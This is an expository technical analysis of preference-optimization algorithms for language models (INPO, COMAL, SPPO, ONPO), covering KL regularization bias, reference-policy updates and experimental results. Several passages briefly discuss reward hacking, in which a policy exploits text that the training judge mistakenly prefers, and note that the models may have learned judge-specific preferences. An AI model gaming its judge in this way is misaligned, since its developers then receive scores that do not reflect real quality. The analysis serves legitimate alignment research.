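With $\tau = 0$ this gives $\alpha = \gamma = 4/11$, the Nash policy of the original game. For positive $\tau$, we can solve numerically with a few lines of code.

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Worst-case win rate |
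|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash policy, original game | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 50% |
| Nash policy, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 47.1% |
| Nash policy, $\tau = 1$ | 0.185 | 0.471 | 0.344 | 36.7% |
| Reference policy | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 36.0% |

The last column shows the policy's win rate against its best opponent. In the last three rows, that opponent always answers $c$. With $\tau = 1$, the regularized Nash policy is barely better than the initial policy. With $\tau = 0.1$, its win rate rises most of the way to 50%, and with INPO's published value of $\tau = 1/600$, it reaches 49.9%.

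There is an exact formula for the loss. Averaging the equilibrium condition over the policy's own responses determines the constant, because the policy ties with itself, and then

$$p(y) - \tfrac12 = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi^*_\tau(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

The left side is the advantage of an opponent who always answers $y$. The best opponent therefore always gives the response whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor relative to the reference policy. At this equilibrium, only the penalty stops the policy from shifting more probability to that response.

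In the toy game no log-ratio is large, so a small $\tau$ makes the bias negligible. For text, the bias may not be negligible. Suppose a response $z$, or a whole style of responses, beats all other responses with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, while those others tie with one another. The Nash policy of the original game always outputs $z$. In the regularized game, $z$ has a win rate exactly $\delta$ higher than the other responses against any policy, so its odds at equilibrium are its odds under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{\delta/\tau}$.

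For a style that wins 55% of the time, this factor is $e^{30}$ at $\tau = 1/600$, or about ten trillion, so the equilibrium policy adopts the style unless the reference policy almost never produces it. At $\tau = 1/30$ the factor is only 4.5, so a style that makes up 1% of the reference policy's answers rises to about 4%. The choice of $\tau$ therefore matters much more for small, consistent improvements than for large ones.

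### The case for a fixed reference policy

Zhang and colleagues keep the regularization term because it guards against reward hacking and because their proof that the last policy converges depends on it. That proof doesn't cover the published settings, so the practical reason to keep the term is mainly to guard against reward hacking.

The same calculation shows how much the penalty protects against reward hacking. Let $z$ be a kind of text that the judge mistakenly prefers to other text, say with probability 90%. The Nash policy of the original game would consist entirely of such text. The penalty prevents this only if the reference policy gives $z$ a probability well below $e^{-0.4/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1/600$ that threshold is $e^{-240}$, or about one in $10^{104}$, so the penalty offers almost no protection. At $\tau = 1/30$ it is about one in 160,000, so the penalty would suppress many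 kinds of strange text.

But a penalty that strong also suppresses most real improvements, because the formula depends only on how often $z$ wins and how rare it is. A developer who trusts the reference policy more than the judge may want this. If the judge is reliable and the reference policy is weak, the same penalty mainly prevents the model from improving.

### Moving the reference policy

COMAL, short for Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm, uses the penalty without accepting its bias. Liu and colleagues solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference policy, and start again:

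```
π_ref ← starting policy
repeat:
    run INPO for K rounds, starting from π_ref, with π_ref as reference
    π_ref ← the policy that INPO returns
```

The idea comes from the conceptual prox-method, an older algorithm for zero-sum games. The inner loop can use INPO or any other method that solves the regularized game. Liu and colleagues also write out versions with SPPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 already replaced the reference policy in GRPO every 400 steps.

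To see why this works, let $\pi^+$ be the Nash policy of the regularized game with reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\pi^*$ be a Nash policy of the original game. Inserting $\pi^+(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y)/\tau}/Z$ into the KL divergences gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^+) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac1\tau\Big[P(\pi^*\succ\pi^+) - \tfrac12\Big].$$

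Neither term on the right can be negative, since $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any policy. Each replacement therefore brings the reference policy closer to $\pi^*$. This holds for every $\tau > 0$, so a developer can change $\tau$ between stages and never has to shrink it to zero.

In the three-response game with $\tau = 0.1$ and exact solutions, the first three stages give:

| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)$ | Worst-case win rate |
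|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.122 | 36.0% |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.021 | 47.1% |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.0042 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.0008 | 49.3% |

With the same $\tau$, INPO would stay at stage 1. Each stage here removes about 80% of the remaining divergence. With $\tau = 1$, a stage close to the Nash policy would remove only about 4%, because the solution can't move far from its reference.

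Liu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a Nash policy of the original game. In the version published at ICLR 2026, the proof no longer requires exact solutions. An error in stage $t$ that shrinks like $1/t^4$ is enough, and reaching it takes a number of mirror descent rounds that grows only logarithmically in $t$. They don't say how fast the stages converge, and they think a rate that holds for all games is unlikely.

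The theorem also assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This is a strong condition for text, although Liu and colleagues call it mild. Any response that a Nash policy uses must tie with that policy, so even gibberish that the starting model can produce would have to win half of its comparisons against the Nash policy. The identity above doesn't need this assumption. If one response clearly beats all others, the bracket must shrink to zero over the stages, which happens only if the policy approaches that response.

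### Simulations of the three-response game

Liu and colleagues also ran SPPO, INPO and COMAL on this cycle, with $\eta = 3.3$. SPPO circled the Nash policy, as iterated IPO had, and followed nearly the same path as exact mirror descent. INPO, with $\tau = 0.1$, settled at a different policy with a constant duality gap, which is 0.06 by the calculation above. COMAL, with 200 stages of 25 rounds each, was the only method to reach the Nash policy, and its gap fell to about $10^{-11}$.

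INPO's remaining gap depends on $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$ the gap would be 0.009, which few people would notice in a language model, but INPO would converge more slowly. Near its equilibrium, it would need almost 1,000 rounds to shrink the remaining deviation by a factor of $e$, compared with about 35 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$. COMAL can use $\tau = 0.1$ and correct the bias by moving the reference policy.

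Wang, Ma and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2025). It also solves a series of regularized games with a moving reference policy, the "magnet", and its last policy converges in the original game. According to Liu and colleagues, the proof requires an exact solution of each regularized game, and the experiments report win rates against the base model and compare the method only with reward-based methods such as DPO. The experiments therefore don't show whether moving the reference improves on INPO.

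RSPO, from Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), instead lets developers replace the KL penalty in self-play with other divergences. Liu and colleagues note that RSPO's last iterate doesn't reach the Nash policy of the original game. Another divergence can change which departures from the reference policy are heavily penalized, but any smooth penalty toward a fixed policy will generally still move the equilibrium.

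### Dropping the term

ONPO (Zhang et al.) relies on the KL penalty in each step to keep the model near its starting point. How well this works depends on the number of rounds.

Suppose one response's win rate is ten percentage points higher than another's in every round. With $\eta = 0.005$ and no reference term, exact mirror descent widens the difference in their log-probabilities by 20 nats each round. With $\tau = \eta/3$, the difference widens by at most 60 nats in total.

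| Rounds | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 nats | 42 nats |
| 5 | 100 nats | 52 nats |
| 42 | 840 nats | 60 nats |

For the three to five rounds used in the ONPO experiments, the two versions stay within a factor of two of each other. Over long runs, the penalty in each step is no substitute for regularization toward the reference policy. ONPO scores higher than INPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, but it also changes the update rule, so the comparison can't settle the question.

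### INPO's ablation

Zhang and colleagues tested the regularization term by setting $\tau$ to zero in the loss. The training preferences came from either a model that compares two responses or a Bradley-Terry reward model. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against a fixed set of reference answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and MT-Bench scores are GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10.

| Training judge | Reference term | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
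|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | with | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| Preference model | without | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| Reward model | with | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Reward model | without | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |

All six comparisons favour the term, and Zhang and colleagues call the margin clear, but it is small compared with the noise. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so a score of 42% has a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.5. For Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the corresponding figures are 2.2 and 3.1. Some of the error cancels because both models answer the same prompts, but differences of 1.0 and 1.3 points could easily come from the choice of prompts. The agreement among the six results is somewhat more persuasive, although they come from only two pairs of models and the same sets of prompts.

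Even if the effect is real, three rounds are too few to show whether the regularized equilibrium is a better target. By the calculation for ONPO, an exact three-round run moves about 40% further from the starting model without the term. A developer could limit movement similarly by keeping $\tau$ at zero and increasing $\eta$. The small differences also suggest that reward hacking was not a serious problem in these runs. GPT-4 was not the training judge, so heavy exploitation of the training judge should have lowered the scores of the version without the term.

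### Forty-two rounds with a small model

Liu and colleagues ran much longer tests. They first fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-1.5B on example conversations. They then split about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset into six parts and used one part per round. In each round, the current model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a preference model picked the best and the worst for training. Runs lasted up to 42 rounds, or seven passes over the prompts.

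They compared four settings:

- Iterated IPO, with $\eta = 0.002$ and no fixed reference policy.
- INPO-Small, with $\eta = 0.002$ and $\tau = \eta/3$.
- INPO-Large, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = \eta/3$.
- COMAL, which was identical to INPO-Small for two passes. After that, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference policy and raised $\eta$ to 0.01.

Iterated IPO improved fastest at first but began to fall behind after one pass, and its responses quickly became much longer. INPO improved for longer, but INPO-Small made almost no progress between rounds 12 and 24, and both versions declined after the fifth pass. Liu and colleagues suspect convergence or overfitting. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass.

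The same preference model that supplied the training labels also judged the final comparisons, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The win rates are whole multiples of 1/805, which implies one verdict per prompt. Near 50%, the standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points},$$

and a win rate has to be outside the range from 46.5% to 53.5% to differ from a tie at the usual 95% level. This accounts only for the choice of prompts. Repeating the training with another random seed could change the results further.

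In comparisons of each run's best checkpoint, INPO-Small beat iterated IPO 55.28% of the time, which is three standard errors from a tie. COMAL beat INPO-Small 51.30% of the time, which is less than one standard error from a tie and so gives no evidence that COMAL is better. INPO-Large beat iterated IPO 51.80% of the time, which is also inconclusive.

At the final checkpoints, INPO-Small's win rate against iterated IPO had fallen to 50.93%, and COMAL beat INPO-Small with a win rate of 56.77%. In this experiment, a fixed reference policy thus gave a better peak than having none, but no lasting advantage. It is unclear why COMAL sustained its performance better, because Liu and colleagues changed the reference policy and $\eta$ together. The natural comparison would have been INPO-Small with the old reference policy and the same increase in $\eta$ after two passes.

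### Larger models and eighteen rounds

For the ICLR 2026 version, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B over 18 rounds, or three passes. COMAL now replaced the reference policy after every pass. The table gives win rates in percent, judged by the training oracle, with the Qwen2-1.5B results for comparison. For the two larger models, it shows results from the best checkpoints of INPO and iterated IPO and the last checkpoint of COMAL.

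| Run | INPO over iterated IPO | COMAL over iterated IPO | COMAL over INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, best checkpoints | 55.3 | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, final checkpoints | 50.9 | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.2 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 57.9 |

INPO's fixed reference policy helped the smallest model at its peak, made no measurable difference with Qwen2.5-7B, and may have hurt slightly with Llama. For the larger models, COMAL's lead over both methods is well outside the sampling error. The Qwen2.5 comparison is more informative because all methods used $\eta = 0.002$ throughout. With Llama, COMAL again changed $\eta$ as well as the reference policy, raising $\eta$ from 0.002 to 0.1 after the first pass.

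$\eta$ was changed because INPO and iterated IPO both got rapidly worse in the seventh round of Llama training at $\eta = 0.002$, so the fixed reference policy did not keep INPO's training stable. The ratio $\tau/\eta$ was held at one third, which made $\tau$ only 1/1500.

Increasing $\eta$ to 0.1 made both methods more stable, but in INPO it also raised $\tau$ to 1/30. At that value, a ten-point difference in win rate can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 20, however long training continues. After 18 rounds, INPO lost 83% of its comparisons with a model trained by a single pass of ordinary IPO. Iterated IPO with the same $\eta$ and no reference term came within one percentage point of a tie with its own best earlier checkpoint. The fixed reference policy clearly limited the model's performance here, although a smaller $\tau$ at the same $\eta$ might have avoided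 this.

These runs don't test whether COMAL handles preference cycles better. As their oracle for the larger models, Liu and colleagues averaged the preference probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models, to imitate disagreement between annotators. Such an average is generally not a Bradley-Terry model, but with equal weights it can't produce a cycle. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between two responses' rewards under the two models, then

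$$\tfrac12\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\sigma(d_2) > \tfrac12 \iff \sigma(d_1) > \sigma(-d_2) \iff d_1 + d_2 > 0.$$

The oracle always favours the response with the higher total reward. The Nash policy of the original game therefore gives the top-ranked response every time, apart from exact ties, and iterated IPO with small enough steps does not cycle. COMAL's advantage in these runs must therefore come from something other than avoiding cycles. Liu and colleagues argue that the freedom to move further from the starting model alone doesn't explain the advantage, because iterated IPO has even more freedom and still loses to COMAL. Replacing the reference policy only once per pass may be a useful compromise between INPO's limit on total movement and iterated IPO's instability.

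The advantage also largely disappears with a different judge. Liu and colleagues scored the same models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with GPT-4:

| Model | Benchmark | Iterated IPO | INPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 43.8 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 42.9 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | 64.5 | 62.2 | 63.0 |

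Iterated IPO scores higher than both COMAL and INPO in the same three of the four rows. Most of these gaps are again within the noise, but they don't support the small benefit of the reference term in INPO's own ablation. Liu and colleagues reply that Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed opponent, which isn't what COMAL optimizes, and that they evaluated iterated IPO at its best checkpoint. Both points are fair, but a model that wins about 60% of direct comparisons under the training judge and shows no consistent lead under GPT-4 may partly have learned preferences specific to the training judge.

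Removing the fixed reference policy didn't noticeably damage other abilities, since the model trained without it lost about as much as the one trained with it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 77.0% before training, 77.5% after COMAL, 73.0% after INPO and 71.5% after iterated IPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, its score fell from 66.4% to 63.3% after COMAL, 61.7% after INPO and 62.6% after iterated IPO.

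## The training recipe and where it departs from the derivation

INPO's derivation assumes that the two responses in each training pair are sampled independently from the current policy, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. The published runs clearly break the first assumption and probably break the second.

### One round in practice

Zhang and colleagues took most of their procedure from a 2024 workflow for online RLHF by Dong and colleagues. They started from a LLaMA-3-8B model already fine-tuned on example answers and trained it for three rounds. Each round has four steps:

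1. Take a new set of prompts. The names of the published prompt sets suggest 20,000 per round.
2. Have the current policy write eight responses to each prompt.
3. Have a judge model pick the best and the worst of the eight.
4. Train on these pairs with INPO's loss.

They ran the recipe with both judges from the ablation. With the Bradley-Terry reward model, the best and worst responses are those with the highest and lowest scores. The preference model only compares responses in pairs, so they find the best and worst with a knockout tournament.

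The tournament starts with four matches. The four winners play three more knockout matches to decide the "best" response $y_w$. The four losers also play three matches, but the loser of each one advances, and the last response left is the "worst" response $y_l$. The judge then compares $y_w$ and $y_l$ in an eleventh match, and the pair enters the training set only if $y_w$ wins. When a match is tied, the response listed first counts as the winner.

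The learning rate warms up to $5\times10^{-7}$ over the first 3% of training, then follows a cosine decay. The batch size is 128. Zhang and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.005$ from the values 0.1, 0.01, 0.0075, 0.005 and 0.002, and set $\tau$ to a third of $\eta$ without a separate search. If all 20,000 prompts yield a pair, one pass over the data takes about 156 gradient steps.

Using new prompts in every round departs slightly from the theory. In the derivation, each prompt has its own game, and the policy takes one step in that game every round. In training, each prompt gets only one step in total, so any further progress on it must come from training on other prompts.

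Zhang and colleagues don't analyse how selecting pairs affects the loss or whether training can reach the target margin, so the arguments below are inferences from their loss and settings.

### What selection does to the loss

With independent pairs, each response is compared with random opponents, so its average label reflects its win rate. The best and worst of eight responses are not a random pair, because the judge chose each by comparing it with the others.

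A network that fits a single pair on its own drives the margin to $1/(2\eta)$, where the squared loss is smallest, whatever the win rates. If $\eta = 0.005$ and the two responses have win rates of 52% and 48%, the exact update has a margin of $0.04/0.005 = 8$ nats, but the fitted margin is 100. This happens with or without selection, but selection matters when a network pools many pairs. With independent pairs, some verdicts go the other way, and the average comes out right. Selection removes many of those opposing verdicts, so more data doesn't fix the average.

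Suppose half of the model's responses are formal and half are informal. The judge prefers an informal response to a formal one 60% of the time and judges each match independently. The correct margin for the informal style is 20 nats. After the tournament and the final check, the informal response wins in 84% of the retained pairs that contain one response of each style. A network that can distinguish responses only by style would therefore learn a margin of 67 nats.

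### The tournament on a preference cycle

If the judge's verdicts follow a strict ranking, the tournament always finds the best and worst responses, and the final check never removes anything. If the verdicts contain a cycle, the result depends on how the responses are paired.

Suppose the judge in the earlier three-response example always gives the majority verdict, so $b$ beats $a$, $c$ beats $b$, and $a$ beats $c$. Suppose also that the eight samples are two $a$'s, four $b$'s and two $c$'s. In the table, the first two matches form one half of the draw and the last two form the other.

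| First-round matches | "Best" | "Worst" | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$c$, $a$–$b$; $b$–$b$, $b$–$c$ | $c$ | $b$ | $c$ wins, pair kept |
| $a$–$c$, $b$–$c$; $a$–$b$, $b$–$b$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ wins, pair kept |
| $a$–$b$, $a$–$b$; $b$–$c$, $b$–$c$ | $c$ | $a$ | $a$ wins, pair dropped |

The first two rows have the same four opening matches in a different order, yet $b$ is the worst response in one and the best in the other.

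With current probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, the final check removes an average of 44% of prompts over random samples and draws. Another 15% end with two copies of the same response, which have no effect on training. The remaining 41% give usable pairs.

The pairs that the check removes are not a random subset. In 29% of all prompts, the tournament declares $c$ best and $a$ worst, and then $a$ beats $c$. That match is direct evidence of the cycle, and the recipe throws it away. Among independent pairs of different responses, 19% would show $a$ beating $c$, but among the retained pairs only 6% do. With unlimited data and training to the minimum, the margins at $\eta = 0.005$ would be:

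| Margin | Exact update | Fit to the retained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ over $b$ | 40 nats | 79 nats |
| $b$ over $a$ | 10 nats | 50 nats |
| $c$ over $a$ | 50 nats | 129 nats |

Selection keeps the order of the three responses here but inflates their margins by different factors. The margin of $b$ over $a$ is five times as large as it should be, and the margin of $c$ over $b$ is twice as large. So even unlimited data and perfect optimization wouldn't give the mirror descent step at the chosen $\eta$, or at any other.

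The final check is sensible if one takes failure as a sign of an unreliable judge, but it is an odd choice for a method meant to handle preferences that don't form a ranking.

The tournament may also depart from the derivation in how it decides a winner. The tie rule suggests that it picks whichever response is more likely to be preferred. A response that 51% of people prefer would then always win, whereas in the theory it wins 51% of the time. This would change the game being solved. In the three-response example, the Nash policy would move from $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ to one third each.

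### What selection buys

The main benefit of selecting pairs is a clearer training signal from each one. In the example with two styles, a pair with one response of each style is ordered correctly 60% of the time if drawn independently and 84% of the time if selected. This matters when a run trains on only a few tens of thousands of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also stress that the tournament saves judge queries. For $K$ responses (with $K$ a power of two), it takes $3K/2 - 1$ comparisons, which for $K = 8$ is 11 instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. This saves queries relative to methods that estimate win rates, such as SPPO. But INPO's own algorithm needs only one comparison per training pair, while the tournament with $K = 8$ uses 11 for at most one pair.

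A developer could use the same eleven comparisons to label eleven independent pairs. In the two-style example, these would give slightly better evidence of which style the judge prefers, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.47 per prompt instead of 0.40. But the policy would write 22 responses instead of eight, and training would process eleven pairs. Selection therefore mostly saves generation and training time.

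Neither the INPO paper nor the ONPO paper compares selected pairs with independent ones, so they don't show how much of INPO's performance comes from the selection. Zhang and colleagues reused the tournament for ONPO and left better ways of choosing preference data to future work. They note that Direct Nash Optimization, a related method from 2024, also trains only on pairs with a large margin, but because its practical loss best approximates the theoretical one when one response is far better than the other.

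### A target of 100 nats

Expanding the loss shows what a target margin of 100 nats means for training:

$$(h_t - 100)^2 = 10{,}000 - 200\,h_t + h_t^2.$$

As long as $h_t$ is small, the linear term dominates. At a margin of 10 nats, the gradient with respect to $h_t$ is still 90% of its value at zero. In this range, the loss pushes every margin wider with nearly constant strength.

Real runs seem unlikely to reach the target, though Zhang and colleagues report no measured margins for INPO or ONPO. Unless training makes many passes over the same pairs, the margin on a pair comes mostly from what the model has learned on other prompts. A margin of 100 nats would mean that the policy favours the better response over the worse one about $10^{43}$ times as strongly as the mixture of the reference and current policies does.

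If training stops long before reaching the target, the learning rate and the number of gradient steps determine how far the policy moves in a round, and $\eta$, which is supposed to control this, has little influence. With $\tau/\eta$ fixed at one third, $\eta$ affects the loss only through the target. Doubling a distant target roughly doubles the gradient, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients and so largely cancels the change.

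The reference policy loses most of its influence too. The gradient for one pair is

$$-2\Big(\frac{1}{2\eta} - h_t\Big)\,\nabla \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_t$ appear only inside $h_t$. Suppose that after two rounds the policy favours a response by 15 nats more than the reference policy does. With $\tau/\eta = 1/3$, the next round starts at $h_t = 5$ and the bracket is 95. With $\tau = 0$ it is 100. A difference of 5% could explain why removing the reference term had so little effect in INPO's ablation, but without measured margins this remains a guess.

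### The direction of the push

Stopping early doesn't make the updates meaningless. With independent pairs, the expected gradient of the margin at the start of a round is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l)\big]\Big|_{\pi=\pi_t} = 4\,\nabla P(\pi \succ \pi_t)\Big|_{\pi=\pi_t}.$$

This follows from the cross term in the equivalence proof, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the policy's own samples. The first steps therefore raise the win rate against the current policy as directly as possible. Early stopping loses the controlled step size that the convergence theorems depend on.

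With the best and worst of eight, the direction changes. If the judge's verdicts follow a strict ranking and exact ties are negligible, a response that beats a share $p$ of the current policy's responses is the best of eight with a probability proportional to $p^7$, and the worst with one proportional to $(1-p)^7$. Its log-probability gets a weight of

$$8\big[p^7 - (1-p)^7\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad 2(2p - 1).$$

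| Win rate of the response | Weight with independent pairs | Weight with best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 |

Below 50% the weights are the same with a minus sign. Selection puts most of the weight on responses with very high or very low win rates and almost none on those in between. The weight still increases with the win rate, so better responses gain relative to worse ones, which may be enough for a short training run. The formula applies exactly to the reward-model judge, again apart from ties, and to a preference model only as far as its preferences form a ranking.

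### Does $\eta$ matter in practice?

If the target is out of reach, results should barely depend on $\eta$ until $\eta$ is large enough to bring the target close. The available evidence roughly fits this prediction.

Zhang and colleagues varied ONPO's step size from 67 to 200 with Mistral-Instruct as the starting model. In INPO's convention, these are values of $\eta$ from 0.015 down to 0.005, with target margins from 33 to 100 nats. ONPO stayed ahead of the best competing method on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard throughout, which they take as a sign of robustness. If the updates were exact, one update on two responses whose win rates differ by ten percentage points would multiply the odds by about 800 at a step size of 67 and by almost 500 million at 200. Little sensitivity over such a range would be expected if the learning rate sets the real step size.

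At $\eta = 0.1$, the target is only 5 nats, and a model may well reach it. In the COMAL experiments, this value made the long Llama runs stable but also limited INPO's performance, so $\eta$ matters at that end of the range.

There is also some evidence that the choice of target has an effect. In the small-model experiments by Liu and colleagues, INPO with a target of 250 nats beat INPO with a target of 50 nats in 53.8% of comparisons between the best checkpoints, which is just outside the sampling error. Over dozens of rounds, the margin relative to the reference policy has more time to build up, so a target of 50 nats could begin to slow training.

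### Code and later settings

The INPO paper links to the starting model, the prompts and both judges. It also links to code for iterative DPO and SPPO, the two methods it compares INPO with, but not to an implementation of INPO. Liu and colleagues released the code and trained models for COMAL, which uses INPO as its inner loop.

Another public codebase comes from *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends the two-player game to several opponents. The codebase's example script also runs three rounds. It removes identical responses, labels the rest with a reward model or a preference model, and computes the fixed policies' log-probabilities before training starts.

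Later users kept the peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ but changed much else:

| Training run | Rounds | $\eta$ | Target margin | Batch size | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, original | 3 | 0.005 | 100 nats | 128 | 8 |
| ONPO | 3 or 5 | 0.01 | 50 nats | 128 | 8 |
| INPO on Qwen2-1.5B | up to 42 | 0.002 or 0.01 | 250 or 50 nats | 32 | 5 |

ONPO ran for five rounds starting from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-3 model as INPO, and for three rounds starting from Mistral-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

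For the Qwen2 runs, Liu and colleagues found the best and worst responses by comparing all ten pairs. The choice therefore didn't depend on which responses happened to be matched against each other, but the resulting pair was still selected rather than random. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely, so the responses didn't come exactly from $\pi_t$.

They also made three passes over about 10,000 prompts per round and chose checkpoints by validation loss. One round took about five hours on eight GPUs. Each round had roughly 940 gradient steps, about six times as many as one pass in the original recipe, at the same peak learning rate. If the learning rate and the number of steps determine the size of the update, a round in these experiments may have moved the model much further than a round of the original INPO, and the values of $\eta$ in the table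 are a poor guide to which runs made larger updates.

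## How INPO and SPPO differ

INPO and SPPO differ mainly in their losses. INPO fits the difference between two responses, while SPPO, introduced by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fits each response separately. Zhang and colleagues call SPPO the closest related work to INPO. The training recipes are nearly the same. Wu, Sun and colleagues trained for three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each, with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, using the best and worst of several sampled responses.

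### One response at a time

SPPO works on the original game, with no reference penalty. Its update is plain multiplicative weights,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_t(y)\,e^{p_t(y)/\eta},$$

which is INPO's update with $\tau = 0$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \frac{p_t(y)}{\eta} - \log Z.$$

INPO subtracts the same equation for a second response, so $\log Z$ cancels. Wu and colleagues keep the equation for a single response and replace $\log Z$ with the constant $1/(2\eta)$. Their loss is

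$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{\hat p_t(y)-\tfrac12}{\eta}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat p_t(y)$ is an estimate of the expected win rate. A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely, one that wins less often should become less likely, and one that ties should keep its probability.

In its experiments, SPPO estimates win rates by sampling five responses per prompt and using PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to compare each response with all five. A response's comparison with itself counts as one half. SPPO then trains on only the two responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores.

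REBEL, a method from about the same time, shares features with both. As Wu and colleagues describe it, REBEL compares pairs as INPO does, so $\log Z$ cancels, but it still uses estimated win rates, like SPPO, and regresses on the difference between two of them. With $\tau = 0$, INPO's loss $L_t$ is this same regression before Proposition 6 removes the win rates.

### The exact relation

Take $K$ responses to one prompt, sampled from the current policy. Write $a_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_t(y_i)}$ for their log-ratios, $\bar a$ for the average of these, and $\hat p_i$ for each response's win rate within the batch, again counting the self-comparison as one half. Now apply INPO's loss with $\tau = 0$ to every pair in the batch, weighting the two possible verdicts by their probabilities. Neither paper works out how this total relates to SPPO's loss, but the algebra is short. The pair $i, j$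 contributes

$$(a_i-a_j)^2 - \frac{1}{\eta}\,(2P_{ij}-1)(a_i-a_j) + \text{const}, \qquad P_{ij} = P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

Summed over all pairs, the squares give $K\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2$. In the cross terms, each $a_i$ appears once per opponent, and $\sum_j (P_{ij}-\tfrac12) = K(\hat p_i - \tfrac12)$, so they add up to $-\frac{2K}{\eta}\sum_i a_i(\hat p_i-\tfrac12)$. Since the batch win rates average one half, we can write $a_i - \bar a$ in place of $a_i$ here and complete the square:

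$$\text{INPO, all pairs} \;=\; K\sum_{i=1}^K\left(a_i-\bar a-\frac{\hat p_i-\tfrac12}{\eta}\right)^2 + \text{const}.$$

SPPO's loss on the same batch is

$$\text{SPPO} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^K\left(a_i-\frac{\hat p_i-\tfrac12}{\eta}\right)^2 .$$

Apart from the factor $K$, the only difference is $\bar a$. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

$$\text{SPPO} = \tfrac1K\,\text{INPO} + K\,\bar a^2 + \text{const}.$$

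There is a matching identity for unlimited samples and exact win rates. The average of $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$ over responses from $\pi_t$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi)$, so SPPO's expected loss is

$$\tfrac12 L_t(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)^2 .$$

SPPO is INPO without a reference policy, plus an extra penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. Near $\pi_t$, this penalty is negligible because it is the square of an already small divergence, so both methods start each round in the same direction, the one that directly raises the win rate against $\pi_t$.

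Wu and colleagues make a related point when they compare SPPO to policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning. In that setting, the constant $\tfrac12$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. At the start of a round, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the expected gradient. Later in the round it does, because the model has changed while the samples still come from $\pi_t$.

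Li and colleagues derive SPPO without mentioning $Z$ at all. In their adversarial imitation view, the reward $r(y) = \eta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[(2p_t(y)-1)\,r(y) - r(y)^2\big],$$

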